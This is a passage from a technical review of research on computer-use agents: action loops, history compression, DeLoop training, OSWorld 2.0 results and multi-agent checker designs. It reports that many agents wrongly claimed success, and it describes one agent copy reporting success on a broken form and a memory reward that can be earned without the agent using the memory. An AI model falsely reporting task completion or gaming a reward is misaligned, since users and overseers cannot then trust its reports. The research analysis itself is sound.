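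How the summary is written also matters. Min and colleagues had a model compare summaries that led to few blocked or repeated actions with summaries that led to many, and revise the summarising prompt accordingly. The success rate with the revised prompt was 77.1%, compared with 71.4% for the best other compression method and 85.7% without compression.

### Does a record of the call prevent a repeat?

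Chen and colleagues tested whether a record of the latest call affects how often an agent repeats it. They froze 300 histories, each taken after a summary and just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action, and ran the model on each history with and without the latest call and its result. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and in 48.8% without it.

A record this effective may seem hard to square with loops in 29.0% of full-history runs, but small chances add up. If a model repeated its last call 3.3% of the time at each of 12 steps, about the average length of those runs, the chance of at least one repeat would be:

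1 − 0.967¹² ≈ 33%

Loops become more common as a run goes on. With the full history, they made up 2.3% of the first five steps and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20.

Another test went back to 150 points at which Qwen3-8B had looped and changed what the history contained about the repeated call:

| Information about the call in the history | Share of samples in which the model made the call |
|---|---|
| None, before the agent first made it | 73.7% |
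| A note that the agent had proposed it but not run it | 73.9% |
| The same note, with the result it would return | 29.0% |
| The call and its result, just after the agent ran it | 4.9% |
| The call and its result, followed by the later steps | 16.5% |
| Only the later steps | 53.3% |

Mentioning the call alone did not change how likely the model was to make it. Adding the result made the call much less likely, and a record that the agent had run it lowered the likelihood further. The effect weakened as more steps followed.

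Screen agents often lose the result of an action before the record of the action itself, because harnesses like the one in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) keep the text of past actions longer than the screenshots. None of the six conditions matches this case, so it is unclear whether a record of actions without their results would prevent an agent from repeating them.

### Why a record can also encourage a repeat

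These results seem to contradict Gumaan, who found that recording a failed call made small models more likely to write it again (a negative corrective gain). The studies differ in three ways that could matter. Gumaan's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, while Qwen3-8B has 8 billion. Gumaan's calls had failed, whereas those in the newer study had run and returned a result. Gumaan also invented calls that the models would almost never have written, while Qwen3-8B chose its own.

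A follow-up experiment makes it possible to test the last explanation. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, repeated the measurement with eight models of the same small sizes playing Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. Every recorded move was a failure, but some were moves the model would hardly have considered and others were moves it was about to play. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's most probable output was the failed move:

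| Probability of the move beforehand | No record | Move and failure message recorded | Failure described without naming the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

The same kind of record raised the probability of unlikely moves and lowered that of likely ones. These moves differed in their baseline, meaning how likely the model was to choose them before it received the record. Model size and failure can't explain the reversal, because all the models were small and all the moves had failed.

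Gumaan describes this as flattening. After the record, the log-probability of the failed move rose by only 0.18 for each unit of difference beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that a move consists of one token and that the record leaves its probability unchanged at p* = 10%. Then:

p after ≈ p* × (p before / p*)^0.18

The record would raise a move that started at 0.1% to about 4.4% and lower one that started at 80% to about 14.5%.

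Gumaan hadn't planned this analysis, and part of the pattern is expected because almost any change to the input weakens the link between the probabilities before and after the change. But a description that didn't name the move preserved most of that link (a slope of 0.75), so writing out the move has an effect beyond that of changing the input.

The baseline is therefore the best-supported explanation. It also fits Gumaan's earlier live runs, in which deleting the agent's own failed calls made exact repeats much more common. The rise from 3.3% to 48.8% for Qwen3-8B is in the same direction.

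Model size and whether the earlier call succeeded may still affect how strongly a record of that call discourages a repeat. The small models repeated 38% of their likely moves after a recorded failure, far more than Qwen3-8B's 3.3%, but the two figures come from different models and tasks, and the calls had different outcomes. Large models also don't always make good use of a failure message. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical call in 30% to 45% of cases on two text-based tasks when it planned one step at a time, often right after a failed or empty result. The rates fell to 1.9% and 5.9% when it planned further ahead. It is unclear from these figures whether the record made a repeat more or less likely, because there is no version with the failure hidden to compare them with.

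The games also weaken the case for replacing failed calls with a description, which looked like the best remedy when the failures were invented. For moves the model itself preferred, the repeat rate was 60% with the description and 38% with the full record. Hiding an error that remains in the environment is riskier still. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a false success message cut task success from 45% to 28%.

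### Training an agent on its own loops

The agent often repeats calls that are still in its history, so Chen and colleagues changed the model instead of the history. Their method, also called DeLoop, turns each loop into a training example without needing a correct answer, a reward or a judge.

The server task provides one such example. The method runs the agent on training tasks and finds a looping step, here the repeated search from row 3, column 0. It then looks later in the same run for the first action that isn't a loop and isn't the same call, which here is the call that marks the server at row 3, column 0 as visited. It pairs the two actions as alternative next steps after the history just before the repeated search. Given this history, the model should prefer marking the server to searching again.

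The model learns from such pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this loss:

Loss = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

Δ⁺ is the change in the log-probability of the preferred action since training began, and Δ⁻ is the corresponding change for the looping action. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β was 0.05. At the start, both changes are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

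The training logs show how the loss came down. On average, the log-probability of the preferred action went from −44.0 to −51.1 and that of the looping action from −40.6 to −132.6. This gives:

β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻) = 0.05 × (−7.1 + 92.0) ≈ 4.2

At that value, the loss is about 0.014. The preferred action became slightly less likely, so the model mainly learned what to avoid.

Both the preferred action and the looping action in each pair still matter. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only to imitate the preferred actions, 37.7% of its runs looped. When they kept the looping actions but replaced each preferred action with a random one from the same history, 41.9% of its runs looped.

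For Qwen3-8B, they used 8,000 pairs, 82.6% of which came from runs that had failed. The larger models trained on pairs from their own runs. The table gives results with summaries at 4,096 tokens, in percent:

| Model | Runs with a loop, before | After | Tasks solved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3 | 6.1 | 25.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7 | 26.0 | 49.7 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9 | 12.3 | 45.1 | 52.3 |
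| Qwen3-32B | 38.5 | 12.9 | 37.7 | 44.8 |

Qwen3-8B almost stopped looping but solved hardly any more tasks. The other three models gained between 5.6 and 7.2 points.

Qwen3-8B's choices after training help to explain this. At 250 points where the untrained agent had looped, training lowered the share of looping actions from 15.6% to 6.0%. The model chose the recorded way out no more often than before (19.2% of cases, compared with 20.8%), but it called Done in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%. Some training pairs teach this, because the first action after the loop was a final answer.

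The average run shrank from 15.0 steps to 4.7, so the trained agent also had fewer chances to loop. Shorter runs explain only part of the drop in looping, since the share of looping steps fell from 22.3% to 4.1% even among steps 6 to 10 of the runs that got that far. Answering early did not lower the agent's success rate much. On 164 tasks where the trained agent answered within four steps on average, it took 2.7 steps and solved 30.1% of runs. The untrained agent solved the same share but took 13.0 steps.

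As a side effect, the training reduced repeated calls that returned something new, such as checking a value after changing it, from 10.6% to 5.8% of steps. This could matter more for GUI agents, which often need to repeat an action, for example to refresh a page until a file is ready. Training pairs built from screens would have to avoid penalising those repeats. Chen and colleagues didn't test the method on screens.

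### Blocking the repeat instead

A harness can also refuse repeated calls. When an agent repeats a call, the blocker in *DeLoop* returns the earlier result with a warning instead of running the call again. This cut the share of runs that executed a looping call from 57.3% to 5.7%, about as much as training did.

The model's behaviour hardly changed, though. Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it. Runs took 14.7 steps instead of 15.0, and success was 25.3%. The blocker saved no tokens because the model had to write each call before the harness could refuse it. After training, the model proposed repeat calls in only 13.6% of tasks and used about half as many tokens.

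The blocker may have done harm that offset its benefits, because it refuses every repeated call, including those that would have returned something new, and gives the agent an old result instead. It would be even harder to use in GUI control, where a second click on "Next" repeats the first command but should open a different page.

With the blocker added, the trained model executed a looping call in 1.3% of runs, and its success rate reached 27.7%. The success figure comes from testing only once, so the small gain could be luck.

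### Do loops cause failure?

Runs that contain a loop fail more often. The gap appears in all six models for which Chen and colleagues report it, including these four:

| Model, with summaries | Failed, among runs with a loop | Failed, among runs without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 12% |

This doesn't show that the loops caused the failures, because a hard task can lead to both. Suppose that 200 of 300 tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of a loop and a 5% chance of failure, and that the other 100 are hard, with an 80% chance of a loop and a 60% chance of failure. Suppose also that loops have no effect on whether the agent fails. Then 20 easy and 80 hard runs would have a loop, and 1 + 48 = 49 of these 100 would fail. Of the 200 runs without a loop, 9 + 12 = 21 would fail. The failure rates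 would be 49% and 10.5%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

An early mistake can also lead to both, as in the *CUADebug* case of the slide number.

The training result is better evidence because training changes how often the agent loops. If loops caused the whole gap in Qwen3-8B's failure rates, cutting the loop rate by 51.2 points should have raised success by about 0.512 × 17.2 = 8.8 points, but the actual gain was 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation gives 0.306 × 23.1 = 7.1 points, and the actual gain was 7.2, which seems to strongly support the idea that loops cause failure.

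Two other results count against that reading. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the smaller model's pairs instead of its own, its loop rate fell even further, to 9.3%, but it solved 44.3% of tasks, slightly fewer than before training. When they trained Qwen3-8B only on pairs from other kinds of tasks, it solved 31.3% of CodeGym tasks, up from 25.1%, but still looped in 55.3% of runs. Nearly eliminating loops is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for solving more tasks. Training on these pairs evidently changes more than the tendency to repeat, and the benefit depends on what the agent learns to do instead.

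Loops can presumably still cause some failures by using up the step limit, but the evidence from GUI agents is also consistent with loops having a limited effect on success. In Favreau and colleagues' tests on AndroidWorld, 20 of 105 failures by a single-agent system were repetitive loops. When they removed the loop detector from their full system, which divides the work among several models, success changed by +0.6 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to +6.1). But the detector triggered in only 22 of 232 runs, so there were few loops to interrupt, and they didn't test it on the single-agent system, which looped more.

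## What GUI agents remember and lose on long tasks

The agents in the CodeGym tests took about 12 to 15 steps per run. Desktop work can take hundreds, with a new screenshot at every step. *OSWORLD 2.0*, from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduced a benchmark of 108 such tasks in June 2026. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the first OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 made about 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the first version.

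In one task, the agent has to file a travel claim. It reads the rules in a guideline, finds receipts in an email inbox, matches them with bank charges, takes personal details from an older claim and attaches the right documents. One run took 493 steps across five applications.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks within 500 steps. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Qwen-CUA's 18.5%, mentioned at the start, is in the same range. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of the first benchmark. These scores don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

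Each task also gives partial credit for an average of 27 checkpoints, and Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the credit overall. Completed tasks earn full credit, so the average for the others was:

(54.8 − 20.6) / (1 − 0.206) ≈ 43%

The paper describes full completion as a hard "last mile", but the typical unfinished run was missing more than half of the credit.

Completion falls as tasks get longer:

| Time a person needs | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
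|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% |

This pattern could occur even if the agents forgot nothing. An agent that gets each stage of a task right 80% of the time would complete 33% of tasks with five stages (0.8⁵) and 11% of tasks with ten. Shorter tasks can also be difficult. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44.4% were hard for the agents, with an average credit below 30%. Some of these involved moving pop-ups or video, which are difficult to handle from occasional screenshots.

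### Loops, lost requirements and skipped checks

To find out what went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label reports of the runs by four models, and people then checked the labels. A run can have several labels. The table gives the percentage of runs with each:

| Label | MiniMax M3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts that don't converge | 95.4 | 81.5 | 56.5 | 90.7 |
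| Drifted from the goal or lost a constraint | 81.5 | 41.7 | 48.1 | 53.7 |
| Stopped early or wrongly claimed success | 75.0 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 79.6 |
| Plausible result that misses a requirement | 95.4 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| Ran short of steps or time | 31.5 | 12.0 | 0.9 | 24.1 |

The very high rate in the first row covers much more than action loops. The label also includes redundant checks, resets and changes of strategy that bring too little new information. An agent that tries three different menus without success could get this label without ever repeating an action.

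The label also applies to the whole run, however brief the repetition. In a separate analysis, the researchers divided the runs into five-step windows and recorded the activity in each. Such repetition almost never took up more than 2% of a model's windows. A run of 318 steps has about 64 windows, so 2% is roughly one window. Most runs can therefore contain some unproductive repetition, even if it takes up very little of each run.

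Some runs consisted mainly of such attempts. The appendix lists their share as 2.8% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Opus 4.7 and 42.6% for MiniMax M3, although the main text gives 24% for MiniMax M3.

Error recovery and repair together took less than 7% of each model's effort. For Opus 4.7, recovery took under 2% and repair about 3%. Checking results, a separate category, took 9.8% of the windows overall. At least three-quarters of each model's runs ended too early or with a false claim of success, so many mistakes evidently went uncorrected.

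One task shows how agents lose requirements. The agent has to fill in a purchase-order workbook according to rules in a team chat, while new messages change the budget and the approved vendor. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook's structure intact but missed a late approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. In the travel claim, Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence but submitted the form with the exact daily allowances and attachments wrong.

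*OSWORLD 2.0* attributes part of this to agents keeping their knowledge of the task only in their reasoning or in compressed versions of it. This explanation is plausible for the travel claim, where the agent had read the details earlier. It fits the missed approval less well, because an agent that doesn't go back to the chat never learns about the new message. The researchers drew these conclusions from reading runs and didn't test the same agents with a different history.

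An agent can also remember a fact and fail to act on it. In one run, an agent noticed that only about 398 MB of disk space remained, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files and filled the disk.

### When the task requires repetition

*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) introduces 100 largely repetitive tasks, such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report or grading a class's exam papers. Each takes a person roughly 50 to 200 steps.

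The agent has to know which item it has reached, and the screen may not show this. If an expense form clears itself after each receipt, the empty form looks the same before the third receipt as before the fourth. Suppose that there are five receipts, and that an agent with no record of its past picks one at random in each of five rounds. The expected number of different receipts it enters is:

5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 3.4

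It would leave out one or two receipts on average and enter others more than once. A loop detector that checks only for repeated screens and clicks couldn't tell these duplicates from useful work.

The best agent tested, GPT-5.4 with its built-in computer use, filled in 68.3% of individual fields correctly and completed 51.4% of items, but finished only 11.5% of tasks. It finished 16.2% of the tasks that people complete within 100 steps and 6.8% of the longer ones. People finished 82.6% of all tasks but completed only 80.5% of items, which is odd because finishing a task should require completing all of its items. The two averages may weight tasks differently.

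Wu and colleagues found that agents often handled items in no fixed order, which made it hard to tell whether any were left. They also stopped too soon. In an insurance claim with five supporting files, GPT-5.4 entered only two before moving on to the closing email, where it put the subject in the address field and never sent the message. In expense reports, an agent could mistake "Invoice submitted successfully" for confirmation that the whole task was done.

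These agents repeated themselves too little, the opposite of an action loop. Training that discourages repetition could make this worse, since the training in *DeLoop* also made Qwen3-8B submit its answers earlier. Nobody has tested whether it does so on these tasks.

Starting afresh for each item keeps the history short, but it can lose information that later items depend on. Wu and colleagues tried this with Agent S2.5, an agent framework running on GPT-5. A coordinator listed the items and gave each one to a new copy of the agent. The share of items completed fell from 25.3% to 16.0%. In one run, the first four copies entered their receipts correctly, but the fifth removed the uploaded receipts, couldn't find the files again and reported failure. The sixth copy had no record of this. It saw a form that was already filled in, uploaded its own receipt and reported success.

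Showing the agent how to process an item worked better. The researchers recorded one person doing part of the task and stored the steps as a graph. At each step, the agent received the part of the recording that best matched its planned action. This raised the share of completed items to 41.2%. The agent still has to keep count of the items itself, because the recording shows only the procedure. The scores measure correct fields, items and tasks, not loops or duplicates.

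### Treating every screen as the first

Gumaan's small models copied failed calls from their history. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and reason as if it had no history, as the two Qwen2.5-VL models mentioned at the start did. *History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents* found the same problem in all the models it compared on a set of Chinese phone tasks.

The evidence comes from the models' written thoughts, and a model could have used the list of past steps without mentioning it.

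The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to mention its past in four stages:

1. The model learned from about 182,000 examples of reading screens, locating targets, summarising actions and reasoning about tasks.
2. It attempted recorded steps, and the researchers collected its mistakes. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote up to three hints for each.
3. In a first round of reinforcement learning, the model received its own wrong thought and action together with the hints, and tried again.
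4. In a second round, it worked without the hints or the earlier mistake, as it would in normal use. The researchers mixed in exercises in locating targets, because training on reasoning alone had made its clicks less accurate.

The reward for each answer was:

r = r_format × (r_action + 0.2 × r_memory)

r_format is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise. r_memory is 1 if a judging model finds earlier steps mentioned in the thought. For clicks, r_action also depends on distance. A correct click 20 pixels from the recorded point earns 1.5, and mentioning the past raises the total to 1.7.

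The agent can receive the memory reward without using the information it mentions. For example, it could write "I have already chosen the meal", choose the meal again, and still receive the 0.2 reward. The action reward discourages this in training, but the rise in thoughts that refer to the past doesn't prove that the past guides the action.

The Chinese phone tasks make it possible to compare results by length. The table gives percentages before any of this training and after all of it:

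| Type of task | Average steps | Steps right, before | Steps right, after | Tasks right, before | Tasks right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeaway | 10.1 | 51.2 | 82.8 | 0 | 24.3 |
| Restaurants | 9.5 | 62.0 | 77.7 | 0 | 11.8 |
| Finance | 4.8 | 57.1 | 76.5 | 18.2 | 35.6 |
| Insurance | 5.0 | 50.5 | 69.2 | 8.2 | 21.8 |

Step accuracy rose most on the takeaway tasks, which are long, and least on the restaurant tasks, which are nearly as long. Before training, the model was at least as accurate per step on the two long types overall as on the two short ones. So it probably completed none of the long tasks because they had twice as many steps to get wrong, not because its memory got worse. The types of task also differ in their apps, and ten steps are few compared with the hundreds in *OSWORLD 2.0*.

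The gains don't show how much the history training contributed, because the first stage taught the model a lot about screens in general. In an ablation, the researchers took the model from the end of that stage and trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on the difficult steps. It scored lower on two other sets of recorded tasks and still tended to ignore the past in its thoughts. But it was trained without the hints, the memory reward and the extra exercises, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. Simply instructing this model to consider the history lowered its scores.

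All these scores come from recorded tasks, so they can't show whether loops became rarer.

### What a hundred steps cost

Anthropic's estimate of 1,000 to 1,800 tokens per screenshot allows a rough calculation for a long run, with 1,500 tokens each. For the text, suppose that each past step takes 250 tokens, made up of the average GUI-Libra thought of 210 and another 40 for the action. At step 100, the input then contains 99 past steps and the current screen:

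- **Every screenshot kept:** 100 × 1,500 + 99 × 250 = 174,750 tokens
- **Last three kept:** 3 × 1,500 + 99 × 250 = 29,250 tokens
- **Past steps as text only:** 1 × 1,500 + 99 × 250 = 26,250 tokens

Smaller images make a big difference. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiconAgent*, shrink their phone screenshots, and two past ones add 990 tokens to the input, or 495 each. The table includes this lower figure and the total for all 100 inputs, since the harness sends the history again at every step:

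| Screenshots kept | Step 100, at 1,500 each | Step 100, at 495 each | All 100 inputs, at 1,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every one | 174,750 | 74,250 | 8.8 million |
| Last three | 29,250 | 26,235 | 1.7 million |
| Current one only | 26,250 | 25,245 | 1.4 million |

These figures leave out the instructions and tool descriptions. The computation required may also rise more slowly than the totals suggest, because systems can reuse earlier results for unchanged parts of the input.

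Keeping only the last three screenshots instead of all of them cuts the input at step 100 by 83%. Keeping only the last one saves just 3,000 more tokens, because most of the remaining input is text. With wordier models, the text also becomes a problem. Opus 4.7 wrote about 470 tokens per step on the new OSWorld tasks, so 99 steps would take about 47,000 tokens if the harness kept all the text. At 318 steps, keeping every screenshot would bring the total to about 556,000 tokens, even with the shorter texts.

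### Three ways to keep less and remember more

Researchers have tried to reduce the history without losing what the agent needs. Zhou and colleagues' HiconAgent trains the model to work with compressed screenshots. Tian and colleagues' AgentProg organises the history as a program. Zheng and colleagues add a separate record of the task's progress, called a task state.

| Design | What it keeps | What it drops | What the scores count |
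|---|---|---|---|
| HiconAgent | The last two actions, and their screenshots for part of the computation | The past screenshots after that | Single steps that match a recording |
| AgentProg | The program, its variables and the steps on the current path | Steps from finished rounds of a loop | Completed tasks |
| Task state | All thoughts and actions, three screenshots and a progress record | Older screenshots | Completed tasks |

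None of these scores counts action loops, so a higher score could come from fewer loops, better planning or more accurate clicks.

### Varying and compressing the history

Giving a GUI agent more history doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues ran a model on the same recorded steps with zero, one or two past steps in its input, eight times with each amount. The model did best with two past steps in some cases and with fewer in others, perhaps because old screens distracted it.

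They therefore vary the history length τ during training, with probabilities that change over time:

P(τ) = e^(λτ) / (1 + e^λ + e^(2λ)), for τ = 0, 1 or 2

At first, λ is close to 0 and each history length has a probability of about one-third. When λ reaches 1, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%, so the model trains mostly on the full history it will have in use.

To compress the history, the system removes past screenshots after the first 6 of the model's 36 layers but keeps past actions. In tests of where information travels inside the model, removing past actions in the early layers did more damage than removing past screenshots. The researchers conclude that the relevant details from the screenshots reach later layers through the actions.

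Without special training, compression lowered accuracy on AndroidControl from 52.3% to 47.3%. HiconAgent's training made up for this loss, reaching 52.4% with compression. Most of the benefit came from training the model with and without compression side by side and pushing the two versions towards the same answers. A model trained this way reached 51.0%, compared with 44.9% for one trained only with compression. Varying the history length added the remaining 1.4 points, but choosing the lengths with equal probability throughout gave slightly worse results than not varying them at all.

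Compression reduced the computation by 29%. The paper's headline figure of 60% compares HiconAgent with a model more than twice its size.

In one example, the agent had to enter a flight's departure city. HiconAgent correctly typed Delhi, while the version without this training typed Brussels, the destination. But two past steps are a very short history, and the design doesn't help an agent remember a receipt it read 200 steps ago.

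### A program as the record of progress

AgentProg handles longer histories by first writing a plan in the form of a program. Its instructions are in ordinary language, but it has loops, conditions and named variables. For the expense report, such a program might be:

1. Record the names of all receipt files as {receipts}.
2. For each {receipt} in {receipts}, open it, record {date} and {amount}, and enter them in the form.
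3. Check the total and submit the report.

When the agent reaches the seventh receipt, its input contains the program, the variables and the steps of the current round. The harness leaves out most of the steps for the first six receipts, but can bring back what happened when the agent last carried out the same instruction. The list in {receipts} stays in the input however long the run gets, so the agent can see what remains.

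The record still depends on the model's judgement, because the model decides after each action whether to repeat an instruction, go on to the next or jump elsewhere. If it wrongly marks a receipt as entered, it will skip that receipt. To catch such errors, the agent also keeps a list of assumptions about the app, such as "the name and email fields are filled in", and compares them with each new screenshot. If the app has closed unexpectedly, the agent marks the assumption as false and starts the form again.

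Tian and colleagues tested AgentProg on 19 phone tasks that take more than 30 steps on average. Some require repeating an operation 10 or 20 times, and others require carrying information between apps. AgentProg completed 68.4% of the tasks. UI-TARS, which kept its last five screenshots, came second with 36.8%, but it runs on a different model. M3A is a better comparison because it runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, as AgentProg's planner does, but writes a summary after each step. It completed 28.9%. AgentProg also used UI-TARS to locate its click targets, which may account for part of its lead.

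In the ablations, keeping every step in one flat list lowered the success rate from 68.4% to 39.5%. Removing the list of assumptions lowered it to 35.1%. With either change, the agent completed about six fewer of the 19 tasks, a large effect despite the small sample. On the 116 shorter tasks of AndroidWorld, the same changes lowered the rate from 78.0% to 61.6% and 53.9%, respectively.

In the first ablation, the agent did worse with the flat list than with the shortened history, even though the flat list contained more information. Old rounds of a repeated task look very similar to the current one, so the agent may confuse them.

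### A separate record of the task's state

The task-state record from Zheng and colleagues needs no program and no training. After each action, a second call to the same model receives the agent's thought, its action and the screenshots before and after. It then updates a form with three parts:

- a summary of the overall task
- a list of finished and remaining requirements
- a verdict on whether the last action worked, with advice on what to look at next

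The agent receives this form along with its usual history. The table gives success rates in percent without and with it:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-plus, without | Qwen3.5-plus, with | Kimi K2.5, without | Kimi K2.5, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileWorld | 43.0 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 58.0 |
| MemGUI-Bench | 26.6 | 28.9 | 42.2 | 43.0 |
| VenusBench-Mobile | 15.3 | 20.3 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| AndroidWorld | 61.2 | 57.8 | 51.7 | 55.2 |

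Zheng and colleagues report large gains on MobileWorld, where runs averaged 25 to 30 steps, and the smallest gains on MemGUI-Bench, where runs averaged 52 to 61. These figures don't support their view that the gains on MobileWorld are linked to its long runs. MobileWorld's tasks often involve several apps, which may be a better explanation.

They also removed each part of the form in turn for Qwen3.5-plus. On MobileWorld, the success rate fell from 55% to between 48% and 50%, whichever part was missing. The rate was lowest without the verdict on the last action, so the researchers suggest that this part matters most. But the MobileWorld test had only 100 tasks, so the three versions differ by only one or two. On AndroidWorld, removing the verdict raised the success rate from 57.8% to 63.8%, slightly above the rate without any form.

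The form can mislead an agent if the form divides a task too finely. In one case, the agent inspected items one at a time and ran out of steps, although it could have judged them all from a single screen.

In the letter run, the form might have helped correct the mistake at step 4. The second call would have received a thought about changing the margin, an action that pressed Enter, and a screenshot taken before the action, which showed the margin still at 2 cm. It could have kept "left margin 3 cm" on the list of remaining requirements. But if it had marked the margin as done based on the thought, the agent would have received a form with that error at every later step.

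## One model compared with several

A second call to the same model produced the progress form that Zheng and colleagues tested, so the call that chose a click was no longer the only one to evaluate it. Many designers go further and divide the whole task among several models, or among several calls with different roles. They argue that contradictions and loops arise because one model has to do every job.

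The strongest version of this argument has three parts. First, a single model has to plan, read the screen and aim the click in one output, and these tasks compete. GUI-Libra's early training stages support this, since its models clicked less accurately when they had to write a thought first. Second, the model uses the same history for every decision, although choosing the next receipt requires a list of finished ones and clicking a button requires only the current screen. Third, there is no independent check on the work, so a model that wrongly treats the margin as changed also decides whether the margin is done.

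If the jobs compete within one output, a separate model for clicks should help even on short tasks. If the history causes the errors, dividing it should help most on long tasks. If the missing check causes them, adding a checker should be enough, and one model could keep doing everything else.

### Two early versions of the argument

Wang, Xu and colleagues (June 2024) argued in *Mobile-Agent-v2* that a single phone agent loses its place in a long history of alternating text and screenshots. Their system used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4V in three roles. A planning agent summarized progress in a short text, a decision agent chose each action, and a reflection agent compared the screens before and after each action.

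The system completed 66 of 88 instructions, compared with 38 for its single-agent predecessor. It completed 39 without the planning agent, which condenses the history, and 62 without the reflection agent, which checks the result, so the planning agent mattered far more.

But the new system also gave its models a list of the text and icons on the screen, with their positions. The predecessor used recognition tools only to locate a target it had already chosen. In a separate test on single basic steps, where a long history can't explain the difference, GPT-4V was right 2.7% of the time on its own and 92.7% of the time inside the new system.

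Wang and colleagues also found that the single agent's errors clustered late in its failed runs, while the divided system's errors showed no clear pattern. They took this as evidence that long histories overload a single agent. But a loop would produce the same late clustering, because a stuck agent keeps making errors until the run ends. The comparison covers only the English instructions each system failed, 18 for the single agent and 10 for the divided system.

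*PC Agent* (December 2024) instead divides the work of clicking between a planning agent, which describes what to click, and a grounding agent, which finds it. In one example, the planner describes an "Images" button that doesn't exist. The grounding agent reports that there is no such button, and the planner chooses another target. The grounding agent also looks up which element lies at its chosen coordinates and tries again if the element doesn't match the description.

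Its developers didn't compare it with a single agent. They expected dividing the work to be more effective in the short term, but thought single models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet might eventually become the main approach.

### One instruction in a divided system

*Surfer 2* is a more recent design for browsers, desktops and phones. Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025), in *Surfer 2*, divide the work among four components:

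- The Orchestrator breaks the task into subtasks. Its history contains the plan, its exchanges with the Navigator and the latest screens. For simple tasks, the system skips it.
- The Navigator works on one subtask. At each step it writes a note, a thought and an action.
- The Localizer turns a description such as "blue submit button" into coordinates.
- The Validator reads the Navigator's record and the latest screenshots when the Navigator says it has finished.

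The Navigator still writes its thought and action together, so the two can contradict each other, just as they can in a single agent. Suppose that such a system has an extra checker, which compares each thought with the action before the harness executes it, and that the system receives the instruction from the letter run: set landscape format and a left margin of 3 cm, then save.

| Hand-off | What the receiver could catch | What could go wrong |
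|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to Navigator | The letter is already in landscape format | The subtask says "adjust the margins" and omits the 3 cm |
| Navigator to checker | The thought is to double-click, but the action is Enter | The checker rejects a sound action |
| Navigator to Localizer | The dialog has no such box | "The margin box" fits four boxes, and the Localizer picks the top one |
| Navigator to Validator | The margin still reads 2 cm | The Validator accepts the claim that the margin is done |

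At step 4 of the letter run, the checker could stop the agent from pressing Enter and closing the dialog. But if the Orchestrator had left out the 3 cm width, the Navigator might choose another and enter it correctly. Its thought and action would agree, and only a comparison with the user's original instruction would reveal the error.

The check also has to come after the Localizer has chosen where to click. A checker given only the command "click the margin box" would approve it before the Localizer picked the wrong box.

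None of this necessarily stops the loop at steps 7 and 8. Each click on "Save" matches its thought, and Surfer 2's Validator runs only once the Navigator reports that it has finished. *WorldGUI* (2025) describes a design that checks more often, after planning, before each subtask and after each action. The check after each action could detect that clicking "Save" had done nothing.

Real systems make mistakes at these hand-offs. *Mobile-Agent-RAG* (2025) describes another system, Mobile-Agent-E, whose manager sometimes planned poorly for screens it hadn't seen and whose operator often confused similar buttons. This evidence comes from a case study in a paper presenting a competing design, so it can't show how common the errors are.

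### Checking the action before it runs

*D-Artemis* (Mi, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent with the kind of checker from the example. A manager model writes a thought and an action. The system marks the planned click or swipe on the screenshot, and a smaller model with 7 billion parameters judges whether the action fits the thought. If it doesn't, a corrector rewrites the action. After the action runs, a reflection agent judges its effect and advises the manager.

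The checker was right on 90.97% of 450 test cases, 179 of which contained an error. It wrongly rejected only 3 of the 271 sound actions. The remaining mistakes must therefore be errors that it let through:

450 × (1 − 0.9097) − 3 ≈ 38

The checker missed about 21% of the faulty actions. This figure is approximate because the published percentages don't correspond exactly to whole numbers of cases. The corrector repaired 92.7% of the faulty actions when it received all of them. If it does equally well on those the checker catches, the checker and corrector together would fix about 0.79 × 0.927 = 73%.

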